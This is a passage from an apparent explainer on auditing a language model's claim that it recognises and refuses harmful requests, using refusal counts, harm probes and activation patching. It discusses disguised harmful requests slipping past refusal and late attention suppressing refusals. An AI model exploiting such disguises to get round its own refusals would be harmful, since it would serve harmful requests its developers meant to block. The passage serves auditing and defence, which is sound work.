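The auditor still has to suspect a particular behaviour or a related one. The researchers haven't compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit. The test can suggest that a behaviour exists, but the auditor would then have to test components to find out how the model produces it.

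### A checklist for one claim

Suppose a developer claims, "This model recognises harmful requests and acts on that." An auditor could collect 100 plainly worded harmful requests, a disguised version of each, and 100 harmless requests that closely match the plain ones. The auditor would then run these tests:

| Where | Test | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Count refusals in each set | The claim is false for the harmful requests the model answers |
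| Attention updates | Train a harm probe on separate plain requests, fix its threshold, and apply it to all three sets | The signal of harm is missing at that position, or the probe can't read it |
| Attention updates | Patch them from plain harmful requests into harmless ones | The signal may be readable, but the patched updates aren't enough to cause refusal |
| MLP updates | Compare refusal writing on harmful and harmless requests | The MLPs don't visibly turn the signal into refusal words |
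| MLP updates | Patch them from plain harmful requests into harmless ones | The patched MLP updates aren't enough to change the answer |
| Attention and MLPs | Patch attention, then restore later MLPs, with later attention as a control | Much of attention's effect reaches the answer by a route outside the chosen MLPs |
| Late attention | Reduce its output on harmful requests that the model answered | If refusals rise, late attention was holding them back |

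In a hybrid model, the auditor would repeat the attention tests on the recurrent layers. The probe should, in any model, read both the end of the request and the position just before the answer, because fine-tuning can weaken the signal just before the answer while leaving it intact at the end of the request.

The auditor should also measure how an attention patch affects the final answer. Weng and colleagues patched one update at a time in 31 configurations of models and reasoning modes. Patching attention tended to change the final refusal score but had little effect on the output of the MLP in the same layer. An auditor who checked only that MLP could wrongly conclude that the attention signal had no effect.

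Suppose the model refuses 96 of the plain harmful requests, 35 of the disguised ones and 3 of the harmless ones. The claim is then false for most of the disguised requests, and the remaining tests can help find the reason. If the attention probe flags 94 of the disguised requests and few of the harmless ones, the signal of harm is reaching the position before the answer. If the MLPs also write refusal strongly on the plain requests but weakly on the disguised ones, the model probably fails between recognising the harm and writing the refusal.

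The auditor can test this by patching MLP updates from each plain request into its disguised version. If refusals rise from 35 to 80, stronger MLP updates are enough to restore most of the lost refusals. If refusals barely rise, something else may be counteracting them, and the test of late attention becomes more important.

If the attention probe instead flagged only 30 of the disguised requests, that would point to a different fault. The auditor should then train a second probe on the residual stream at the words of the request. If the second probe detects harm, attention may be failing to carry the signal forward, and tracing the attention patterns could show why. If it doesn't, the model may not represent these requests as harmful, or the probe may have learned only the wording of plain requests. Training the second probe on other disguised requests and testing it on new ones would help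 distinguish these explanations, and concept-targeted attribution could show which features the probe relies on.
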